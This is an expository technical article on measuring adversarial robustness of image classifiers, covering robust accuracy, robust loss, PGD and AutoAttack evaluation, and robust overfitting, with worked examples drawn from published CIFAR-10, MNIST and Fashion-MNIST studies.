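# Measures of adversarial robustness beyond robust accuracy: loss, confidence and related scores on perturbed inputs

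## What robust accuracy measures and what it leaves out

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Images are the best-studied case. An image classifier may label a ship as a truck after an attacker shifts every pixel by a few shades, and neural networks that haven't been trained to resist such changes almost always misclassify the altered images. Researchers have proposed many defences and mostly compare them by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each input within a fixed limit.

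Robust accuracy records only whether the network classifies each input correctly under attack. Researchers therefore often also report the loss on attacked inputs, the network's confidence in its errors, the distance to the nearest error, and the share of perturbations that succeed.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

A classifier with K classes computes one raw score for each class, called a logit and written z(k) here. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

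p(k) = exp z(k) / [exp z(1) + … + exp z(K)]

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Confidence is computed without the true class y, while the cross-entropy loss and the margin both use it. The cross-entropy loss, −ln p(y), is zero when the true class has probability one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The margin is the true class's logit, z(y), minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive for a correct answer and negative for an error.

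Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the confidence is 0.67 whichever class is correct. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41 and the margin is +1. If the second class is correct, the loss is 1.41 and the margin is −1.

Standard training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on inputs that an attack has altered to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

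minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, L the loss, δ the perturbation and E the average over inputs x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss low.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, with size measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Most of the figures below come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

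### Robust accuracy and robust loss

Write f(x) for the class that the network predicts. For n test inputs, the two basic quantities are:

Robust accuracy = (1/n) × number of inputs i with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Robust loss = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

Robust error is one minus robust accuracy.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three definitions of a successful attack. The prediction on the altered input may differ from the network's prediction on the original input, from the true class of the altered input, or from the true class of the original input. Robust accuracy uses the third definition, so it assumes that a perturbation within the budget never changes the true class, for example by making a cat really look like a dog. Malekzadeh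 Goradel and colleagues note that the three definitions nearly coincide for accurate classifiers and small budgets. However, the assumption matters again near the top of the robust accuracy scale.

Loss only partly determines whether an answer is correct. A loss below ln 2, about 0.69, guarantees a correct answer, because the true class then has a probability above one half and no other class can exceed it. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10, about 2.30, guarantees an error, because the true class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have more than a tenth. Between those two values, the answer may be right or wrong. Over a whole test set, robust error can never exceed robust loss divided by 0.69, because every input on which some allowed perturbation causes an error adds at least 0.69 to the sum of worst-case losses. Mądry and colleagues had this kind of guarantee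 in mind when they argued that a small enough adversarial loss rules out every allowed attack. But the guarantee requires the true maximum loss, which nobody can compute for a large network by trying perturbations.

### How projected gradient descent searches for the worst input

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to approximate the maximum. Despite its name, it performs gradient ascent on the loss. The ℓ∞ version works as follows.

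1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point. For each pixel value, its sign gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the budget: if a pixel value is now more than ε away from its original, set it to the nearest permitted value.
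5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the final point as the attacked input.

In symbols, one round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π [ xᵗ + α · sign ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ]

where Π is the projection of step 4. Take a pixel value of 100, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The permitted range runs from 92 to 108. If the random start puts the pixel at 105 and the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Mądry and colleagues used this budget and step size on CIFAR-10, with 7 steps during training and 20 for their hardest test.

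An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of full size ε from the original input. It works well only where the loss is close to linear across the budget. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM inputs with a large budget, the networks overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness against PGD.

### Why a weak attack makes a network look better

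An attack tries only some of the possible perturbations. If it finds one that causes an error, the input is correctly counted as not robust. If it finds none, the input is counted as robust, although an untried perturbation might have caused an error. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Measured robust loss is a lower bound, because the highest loss an attack finds cannot exceed the true maximum, so both measures can overstate the network's robustness.

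Mądry and colleagues found that the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network varied widely with the attack. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, was 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. When the attackers computed their perturbations on a standard copy of the network and transferred them, its accuracy was 86.0%.

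Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the worst case by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and running it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which they took as evidence that gradient-based attacks will not find much higher losses. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Later attacks lowered the accuracy estimate slightly, and an early edition of the RobustBench leaderboard lists a network from their paper at 44.04%.

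That leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the usual test. The same edition lists published defences with clean accuracy around 90% and robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%. Some defences did well in early tests because of gradient masking, where gradients give an attack no useful direction even though errors lie close by. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues try to limit this problem by admitting only networks with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop in the prediction step.

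Their demonstration on 50 images also shows why one attack is not enough. A simple PGD attack left 58% of the images correctly classified, and a stronger attack on the cross-entropy loss left 54%. A further attack, which climbs a different loss function, then broke one more image and brought the figure to 52%. (The same network scores 59.53% on the official evaluation. The bound holds for a fixed set of images, and 50 images are a small sample.)

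AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy. For CIFAR-100, a harder dataset than CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the RobustBench leaderboard lists the AutoAttack result and the best known estimate of robust accuracy in separate columns. One entry adds a component called MeanSparse to an existing adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, the modified network reaches 44.78%, compared with 42.66% for the original. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the modified network's accuracy to 42.25%, so the apparent gain came from the choice of attack.

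### The current level, and the price in clean accuracy

As of May 2026, the highest robust accuracy that Croce and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget is 73.71%, for a very large network published in 2024 with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. A standard network in the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The MeanSparse entry ranks second at 73.10%, but it scores 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, which would put it first, so even the order at the top depends on which attacks have been tried on each model.

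Perfect robust accuracy may be out of reach because some attacked images also fool people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which robustness rose with network size and training set size but levelled off near 90%, partly for this reason. Such images break the assumption that the true class never changes within the budget, yet the formula still counts them against the network. The 90% figure is best read as an extrapolation of the trend, since no listed network comes near it.

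Robust accuracy is usually reported alongside clean accuracy. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. The difference between the two is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies only under attack. The leading network misclassifies about 6% of test images without an attack and a further 20% under one.

Clean and robust accuracy do not show how accurate the network would have been without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the published figures for 186 robust networks from RobustBench and subtracted a standard network's clean accuracy from that of each robust network. It used several reference points, including the best standard network on record for the dataset and a standard network of the same or a similar architecture.

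| Test and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best standard network (points) | Gap to similar architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

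The last column comes closer to the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, since the gap to the best standard network also includes differences in design. It is still a rough estimate, because for 94 of the networks Bunzel found no published figure for a standard network with the exact architecture and used a related one. He also retrained nothing, so training recipes differ too. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-10 gap at 8/255 barely changes (−7.92 points, from 41 networks), while the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to −13.96 points, from only 10 networks.

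The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 trail the best standard network by 5.85 points of clean accuracy on average, roughly half the mean gap for all 98. The gap depends heavily on the choice of standard network. The current leader is 5.8 points below the best standard network, which reaches 99.50%, but only 1.1 points below the standard network that RobustBench lists.

### Two networks with the same robust accuracy

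Suppose two networks, A and B, classify the same four test inputs into two classes, and an attack has found the worst permitted perturbation of each input. With two classes, every score can be calculated from p(y), the probability of the true class. The confidence is the larger of p(y) and 1 − p(y), and the margin is ln [p(y) / (1 − p(y))].

| Attacked input | A: p(y) | A: loss | A: confidence | A: margin | B: p(y) | B: loss | B: confidence | B: margin |
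|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | +2.20 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | +0.41 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | +1.39 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 | −2.94 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 | −0.41 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | −4.60 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.71 | +0.74 | 0.30 | 2.18 | 0.77 | −1.73 |

Both networks classify inputs 1 and 2 correctly and inputs 3 and 4 wrongly, so both have a robust accuracy of 50%. B's mean loss is more than four times A's, and their mean margins have opposite signs. Their mean confidence is similar, at 0.71 for A and 0.77 for B, because it combines right and wrong answers. On the wrong answers alone, mean confidence is 0.58 for A and 0.97 for B.

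Mean loss can supplement robust accuracy but not replace it. A single input can dominate the average, and input 4 accounts for more than half of B's total loss. Also, a network that misclassified all four inputs but gave the true class a probability of 0.49 on each would have a mean loss of 0.71, a third of B's.

Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how many perturbations succeed. An input counts as a failure whether one perturbation within the budget succeeds or half of them do. The peaks that Mądry and colleagues found around a single image were far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, so an attacker may have many separate ways to succeed. The number may not matter much for an attacker who can follow gradients, but it is the most important thing for someone worried about random noise.

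Robust accuracy also leaves out how large a change it takes to make a network fail. If one network fails on an image after a change of 1/255 and another only after 7/255, robust accuracy at 8/255 counts both as failures. It also doesn't measure what happens just outside the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker could slightly exceed that budget.

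Robust networks tend to be less confident than standard ones even without an attack. Salvatore and colleagues report a typical confidence of 60 to 70% for robust networks on CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for many standard networks. A user who wants to set aside doubtful predictions needs to know whether a network's errors under attack have low confidence, as in network A, or high confidence, as in network B.

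Finally, robust accuracy does not measure how wrong the network is. In the two-class example, true-class probabilities of 0.45 and 0.01 each count as one error, but their losses are 0.80 and 4.61. Researchers usually estimate robust loss by running PGD on every test input and averaging the loss at the points where it stops. This estimate depends on the scale of the logits as well as on the predictions. Doubling every logit would leave each prediction unchanged but raise B's mean loss from 2.18 to about 4.0.

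## Average loss under attack in standard and adversarially trained networks

Published values of robust loss differ in which inputs they include, how the attack runs and sometimes which loss function they average, so two values are comparable only when these choices match.

### How to compute mean robust loss

Stutz, Hein and Schiele estimated robust loss for a large set of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021). The procedure below follows theirs but reports a median and a percentile as well as the mean.

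1. Choose a fixed set of test inputs, including those that the network misclassifies without an attack. Stutz and colleagues used the first 1,000 test images.
2. Run PGD on the cross-entropy loss from a random starting point within the budget. They ran 20 steps of 0.007 with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), so four or five steps in one direction take a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget.
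3. Restart the attack from other random points. They used 10 restarts.
4. For each input, keep the highest loss from any restart.
5. Average these highest losses over all inputs, and report the median and the 95th percentile next to the mean.

The maximum in step 4 has to come before the average in step 5. Suppose two restarts reach losses of 0.2 and 1.0 on one image, and 0.9 and 0.3 on another. The average loss is 0.55 for the first restart and 0.65 for the second, but an attacker can pick the restart with the higher loss for each image, which gives an average of 0.95. More restarts can only raise this estimate towards the true robust loss.

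The choice of inputs in step 1 can change the result more than the attack does. Stutz and colleagues found that a network's mean robust loss can exceed that of random guessing, mainly because of extremely high losses on images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Some studies leave these images out. For example, a network with 86% clean accuracy might have a mean loss under attack of 0.4 on the images it classifies correctly without an attack and 4 on the rest. Its mean robust loss would be 0.90 over all images but 0.40 with the misclassified ones left out. Leaving images out also means testing each network on a different set, unless the researcher keeps only the images that all the networks classify correctly.

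Step 5 includes percentiles because the mean can hide a small group of very bad errors. Suppose one network has a loss under attack of 0.1 on 90 images and 5.0 on 10 images, and another has a loss of 0.59 on all 100. Both have a mean loss of 0.59, but their 95th percentiles are 5.0 and 0.59. Only the ten images with a loss of 5.0 are errors by the limits of 0.69 and 2.30 given earlier, so the networks have robust accuracies of 90% and 100% against this attack.

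The word "loss" can also refer to a different function. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to their losses under attack:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. B and E also depend on image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues then converted predicted losses into predicted accuracies, and so estimated that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%.

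However, the "adversarial loss" that Bartoldson and colleagues report is the TRADES loss, not the robust loss defined earlier. The TRADES loss is a training objective that adds the loss on the clean input to a penalty, here given a weight of 5, for any difference between the predictions on the clean and attacked inputs. Their attack also lowers the margin instead of raising the cross-entropy loss, and these two goals can lead to different perturbed inputs. Suppose the true class has a logit of 0 and the two other classes have logits of 1. The margin is −1 and the cross-entropy loss is 1.86. If the other logits are 1.5 and −5 instead, the margin falls to −1.5, but the loss is only 1.70. So their values are useful for comparing their own networks, but not for comparison with a plain robust loss from another paper.

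### Why AutoAttack cannot supply the loss

Stutz and colleagues call AutoAttack, which is used to measure robust accuracy, "unfit to estimate RLoss" (their name for robust loss), because it stops once it finds an error and does not maximise cross-entropy. If the prediction on an image flips at a loss of 0.8 and further steps would raise the loss to 4.0, AutoAttack does not take those steps, because the image already counts as an error.

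Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack from four attacks, and a success by any one of them is enough:

- **APGD on cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- **APGD on a ratio of logits** pushes the input towards each of nine wrong classes in turn. Its objective is a difference between logits divided by another difference between logits, so doubling every logit changes the cross-entropy loss but not this objective.
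- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and uses no gradients.

Only one of the four attacks has cross-entropy as its objective. FAB is particularly unsuitable for measuring worst-case loss, because it returns points on or very close to the decision boundary, where the true class ties with another class. The loss at a tie is at least 0.69, and barely higher if the remaining classes have little probability. The average loss over FAB's points could therefore be near 0.69 for two networks with very different worst-case losses.

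The APGD algorithm is well suited to estimating robust loss if it runs for its full number of steps. It begins with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far. Croce and Hein compared it with PGD with momentum on 1,000 test images, using adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, and its average loss always levelled off below the level that APGD reached. A loss that has stopped rising therefore doesn't show that the attack has found the maximum. Changing the step size or the algorithm is a better check.

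AutoAttack is still useful as a check on the loss estimate. If it causes many more errors than the attack used to estimate the loss, the estimate isn't trustworthy. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, APGD on cross-entropy alone left 44.75% of images correctly classified, and the full AutoAttack left 44.04%. On another published CIFAR-10 defence, the figures were 89.48% and 0.00%. The loss under the cross-entropy attack would be a reasonable estimate of robust loss for the first network and far too low for the second.

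### Loss curves in standard and adversarially trained networks

Mądry and colleagues did much to establish the practice of comparing networks by their loss under attack. They took images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, ran PGD from 20 random points around each on both standard and adversarially trained networks, and plotted the cross-entropy loss after every step. In both kinds of network, the loss rose similarly from every starting point and plateaued after a few steps, but at a much lower value in the adversarially trained networks.

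The difference in loss agreed with the difference in accuracy. Under 20 steps of PGD, the accuracy of their larger standard network for CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 3.5%, while the adversarially trained network of the same size had the 45.8% accuracy reported earlier. They also compared mean loss across network sizes and found that larger networks reached a lower loss on the attacked images used in training.

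In the 100,000 restarts described earlier, the final losses fell in a narrow cluster, which was again much lower for the adversarially trained network. Along a straight line between two of the end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point within the budget.

Based on the clustering, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They called PGD a "universal" adversary in this sense. If the conjecture is right, a short PGD run gives nearly the true robust loss, and restarts add little.

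Restarts increased the error count more than one might expect from the narrow clusters. The table shows the accuracy of the adversarially trained MNIST network at its training budget of 0.3.

| PGD steps | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Accuracy is 3.9 points lower under the strongest setting than under the weakest. A likely reason is that even a narrow range of losses can include the point where the prediction flips. If the final losses on an image range from 0.6 to 0.8, some starting points may produce an error while others don't, even though the average loss hardly depends on the starting point.

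The clustering also only compares PGD runs with each other. It shows that PGD gives repeatable results, but other algorithms may still find higher losses, and APGD did reach a higher average loss on the networks from Mądry and colleagues. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the same networks, accuracy was 3.00 points below the published figure on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 points below it on MNIST. On MNIST the most effective component was Square Attack, which left 88.56% of images correctly classified, compared with 90.57% for APGD on cross-entropy. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so the conjecture doesn't cover it, but it is still relevant when the aim is to find the highest loss within the budget.

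These corrections are small, so PGD was a fairly good guide to the worst case for the networks that Mądry and colleagues studied. This doesn't carry over to networks trained in other ways. Eight of the 49 networks in the main comparison by Croce and Hein lost more than 30 points.

### Three small networks on Fashion-MNIST

Durgule (2026) argues in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* that mean loss can fail to distinguish a robust network from a much weaker one. The preprint compares three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Each network has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Durgule trained one network in the standard way and the other two adversarially, with perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The adversarial training gave equal weight to the clean and attacked losses.

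Durgule tested all three on the 10,000 test images with 20 steps of PGD and three restarts:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Trained at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The loss figures come from separate runs. For each network, Durgule took 3,000 test images that the network classified correctly before the attack, ran 20 steps of PGD from a single random start with a budget of 0.1, and recorded the loss at every step. The standard network's mean loss rose quickly. The mean losses of the two adversarially trained networks rose slowly and followed nearly identical curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440.

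Durgule compares this difference of 0.052 with the 60-point gap in robust accuracy (8.35% against 68.24%) and concludes that mean loss does not reliably distinguish levels of robustness. But the losses are for a budget of 0.1, and those accuracies are for a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the accuracies are 72.98% and 75.26%, a gap of 2.28 points, so similar mean losses are what one would expect if mean loss tracked robust accuracy well.

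The preprint doesn't state which loss belongs to which network, so it's unclear whether the two measures rank the networks in the same order. The rankings match only if the network trained at 0.2 has the lower loss, but even if they don't match, the difference between the networks is small.

A fair test would compare losses at a budget of 0.2, where the accuracies do differ. Durgule also recorded attack runs at that budget but presents only those at 0.1, on the grounds that 0.1 is moderate and matches the training budget of one network.

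The accuracy table implies a minimum for each of the missing losses. At a budget of 0.2, the network trained at 0.1 fails on about 90% of the images that it classifies correctly without an attack. Each failure has a loss of at least 0.69, so the network's mean robust loss on those images is at least 0.63, well above both reported values. The network trained at 0.2 fails on about 19%, which gives a minimum of 0.13.

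These minimums don't prove that the mean losses differ, because a modest number of confident errors could raise the second network's mean. If its loss averaged 2.5 on the images it misclassified and 0.2 on the rest, its mean would be 0.64. The claim that mean loss fails to separate the networks could therefore still be true at 0.2, but the published losses don't test it.

To test Durgule's claim, a researcher could attack both networks at a budget of 0.2, on images that both classify correctly, and take the loss and the accuracy from the same restarts. The claim would have strong support if the mean losses stayed within a few hundredths of each other while the accuracies were 60 points apart. Reporting the results for each training run would also help. Durgule repeated the experiments with three random seeds, but the accuracy table gives a single value per entry and no spread, so it isn't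 clear whether a difference of 0.052 in loss is larger than the usual variation between runs.

### Gradient alignment

Durgule also measured how steady the attack's direction is, using the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. At the first step, the mean similarity was 0.758 (standard deviation 0.208) for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 (standard deviation 0.300) for the network trained at 0.2. In the second network, the similarity rose during the later steps.

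The preprint's abstract describes the alignment patterns of these two networks as quantitatively similar, which is hard to reconcile with values of 0.758 and 0.198. The values do support Durgule's narrower point in the results that high alignment isn't necessary for robustness, since the network with the higher robust accuracy at both budgets has the lower alignment.

Durgule suggests that training at a wider budget flattens the loss around each image, so the attack needs a few steps to find a consistent direction. The gradients may also guide PGD less well in this network, in which case PGD would miss some errors and the 68.24% would be too high. AutoAttack could help settle this because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't depend on gradients, but Durgule leaves that test to future work.

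### Steps to failure

Durgule prefers to measure steps to failure, the first PGD step at which the prediction is wrong. The count starts at zero, so an image that fails after the first update scores 0. At a budget of 0.1, most failures in the standard network came at step 0, while failures in the network trained at 0.1 were spread over many steps. In the network trained at 0.2, a large group of images never failed during the attack. Durgule concludes that steps to failure separates the networks more clearly than mean loss.

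This conclusion is also doubtful for the two adversarially trained networks. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of initially correct images that survive the attack. At a budget of 0.1, this share is 85% for the network trained at 0.1 and 89% for the network trained at 0.2. These shares come from an attack with three restarts, and a single start should leave at least as many survivors. Most images should therefore reach the last step in both networks, yet Durgule describes a peak there for only one of them and gives no counts. Robust accuracy already counts the survivors as correct, so the only new information is when the other images fail.

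An earlier training method used the same count. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which gives more weight to training images close to the decision boundary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that GAIRAT estimates this closeness by counting the PGD steps during which an image keeps its original label.

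*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of attack steps an image withstands can be an unreliable measure of its robustness. One CIFAR-10 image withstood 50 steps of ordinary PGD, which made it look very robust, but its loss had stopped rising at about step 14. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size kept raising the loss and caused an error at about step 15.

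The step count is also capped. With 10 steps, the usual number in training, every image that survives the attack gets a value of 10, whether it is far from the decision boundary or would have failed at step 11. Wang and colleagues found that some images at the cap were vulnerable, yet GAIRAT gives these images little weight. GAIRAT did better than ordinary adversarial training against 100 steps of PGD but much worse against an attack on the margin, and Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the unreliable count. The count also depends on the step size, since halving it can roughly double the number of steps an attack needs to cover the same distance.

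Wang and colleagues propose replacing the count with the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the value is 0.2, and a tie gives 0. This measure varies continuously and doesn't depend on the route the attack took. But its value on attacked images still depends on how strong the attack is, because a weak attack tends to stop at a point where the true class's probability is still well above the others.

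## When robust loss and robust error disagree during training

Adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked training inputs in the hope that the network will also resist attacks on new inputs. This works early in training. Later, the loss on attacked training inputs keeps falling, while the loss and error rate on attacked test inputs both rise. The test loss rises much more steeply than the test error rate, so the damage looks much worse when measured by loss.

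### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this pattern robust overfitting. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, training a large network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. After 100 and 150 epochs they divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by 10. Robust test error under 10 steps of PGD reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

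They found the same pattern on three other image datasets:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

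"Best" refers to the epoch with the lowest robust test error. On the first three datasets, clean error fell slightly between that epoch and the end of training, so a researcher who tracked only clean error would have seen no reason to stop. The ImageNet result is less clear because Rice and colleagues continued training a published network, clean error also rose, and robust error varied widely over the last epochs.

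*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked individual test images between the most robust epoch and the last one. Some images withstood the attack at the most robust epoch but not at the last. The final network still classified most of these images correctly without an attack, but its accuracy on them dropped sharply as the perturbation budget grew. Accuracy was near zero at the full budget because the study selected images that the final network misclassified under attack. The high accuracy without an attack is more informative, because it suggests that the network can still recognise these images but that much smaller perturbations now cause errors.

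According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is weaker at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets up to 8/255. A larger network doesn't remove it. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their network, the best robust error improved to 41.8% and the final robust error to 48.8%, a gap of 7 points.

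Rice and colleagues distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on FGSM inputs resists only that weak attack. A stronger attack on the training images exposes catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting shows up only on test images, where the network fails against the same attack it resists on the training images.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) reviews several explanations, including sharp minima of the loss, memorisation, and perturbations that make an image's label slightly inaccurate. Two of the explanations seem to contradict each other, since one attributes the problem to fitting training images with a high loss under attack and the other to fitting those with a low loss.

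Tian and Mao tested whether attacked images become harder to learn from during adversarial training. They saved checkpoints of a network as it trained adversarially and used each one to attack the training and test images. For each checkpoint, they used standard training to train a new network from scratch on the attacked training images, then tested it on the attacked test images. On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error rose from 3.6% with perturbations from checkpoint 80 to 23.89% with perturbations from checkpoint 120, when robust overfitting set in. On MNIST, where robust overfitting didn't occur, the new network's error stayed low throughout. This is a correlation, but it suggests that part of the problem lies in how the perturbations change during training.

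### Early stopping on held-out data

Early stopping means keeping a version of the network from before the decline. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on the rest. They attacked the held-out images during training and kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that performed best on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that performed best on the test set itself.

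On a held-out set of 1,000 images, an error rate near 47% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is too imprecise to rank two neighbouring checkpoints reliably, but it is enough to detect the decline of 7 or 8 points that matters here.

The choice of checkpoint distorted comparisons between training methods. TRADES, a training objective that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked inputs, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which many researchers saw as a clear advance on ordinary adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on using an early checkpoint. In their own run, the robust error of TRADES rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end of training. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the architecture and attack used for the published TRADES result.

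They also trained without early stopping, using other common remedies for overfitting instead. Masking out a square patch of each training image gave a final robust error of 48.8%, blending pairs of images gave 49.1%, and penalizing the absolute size of the weights gave 53.0%. None of these beat the 46.9% from early stopping. Combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images labelled by a standard classifier gave the only large improvement, lowering robust error to 40.2%.

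Some newer training methods lose very little robust accuracy between their best and last checkpoints. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that, under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, ReBAT had a robust accuracy of 50.72% at its best checkpoint and 50.70% at its last, while the paper's own method, RPAT++, had 51.00% and 50.71%. But robust overfitting still occurs. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer optimizer, learned faster than the usual ones in the early epochs, but its last checkpoint could still be much less robust than its best.

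### Loss and error tracked separately

Rice and colleagues concentrated on robust error, while Stutz and colleagues also tracked robust loss. The baseline in the Stutz study was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with 7-step PGD, with the learning rate cut after epochs 60, 90 and 120.

On the first 1,000 test images, they estimated the loss with the PGD procedure described earlier (10 restarts) and the error rate with AutoAttack. For early stopping, they saved the network every five epochs and chose among the saved copies by running PGD on the last 500 test images, which don't overlap with the first 1,000.

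Robust loss and robust error both began to rise shortly after the first learning rate cut. By the end of training, the baseline had a robust error of 62.8%, compared with 54.6% for the early-stopped version. Its mean robust loss was 3.91 on test images and 0.17 on training images.

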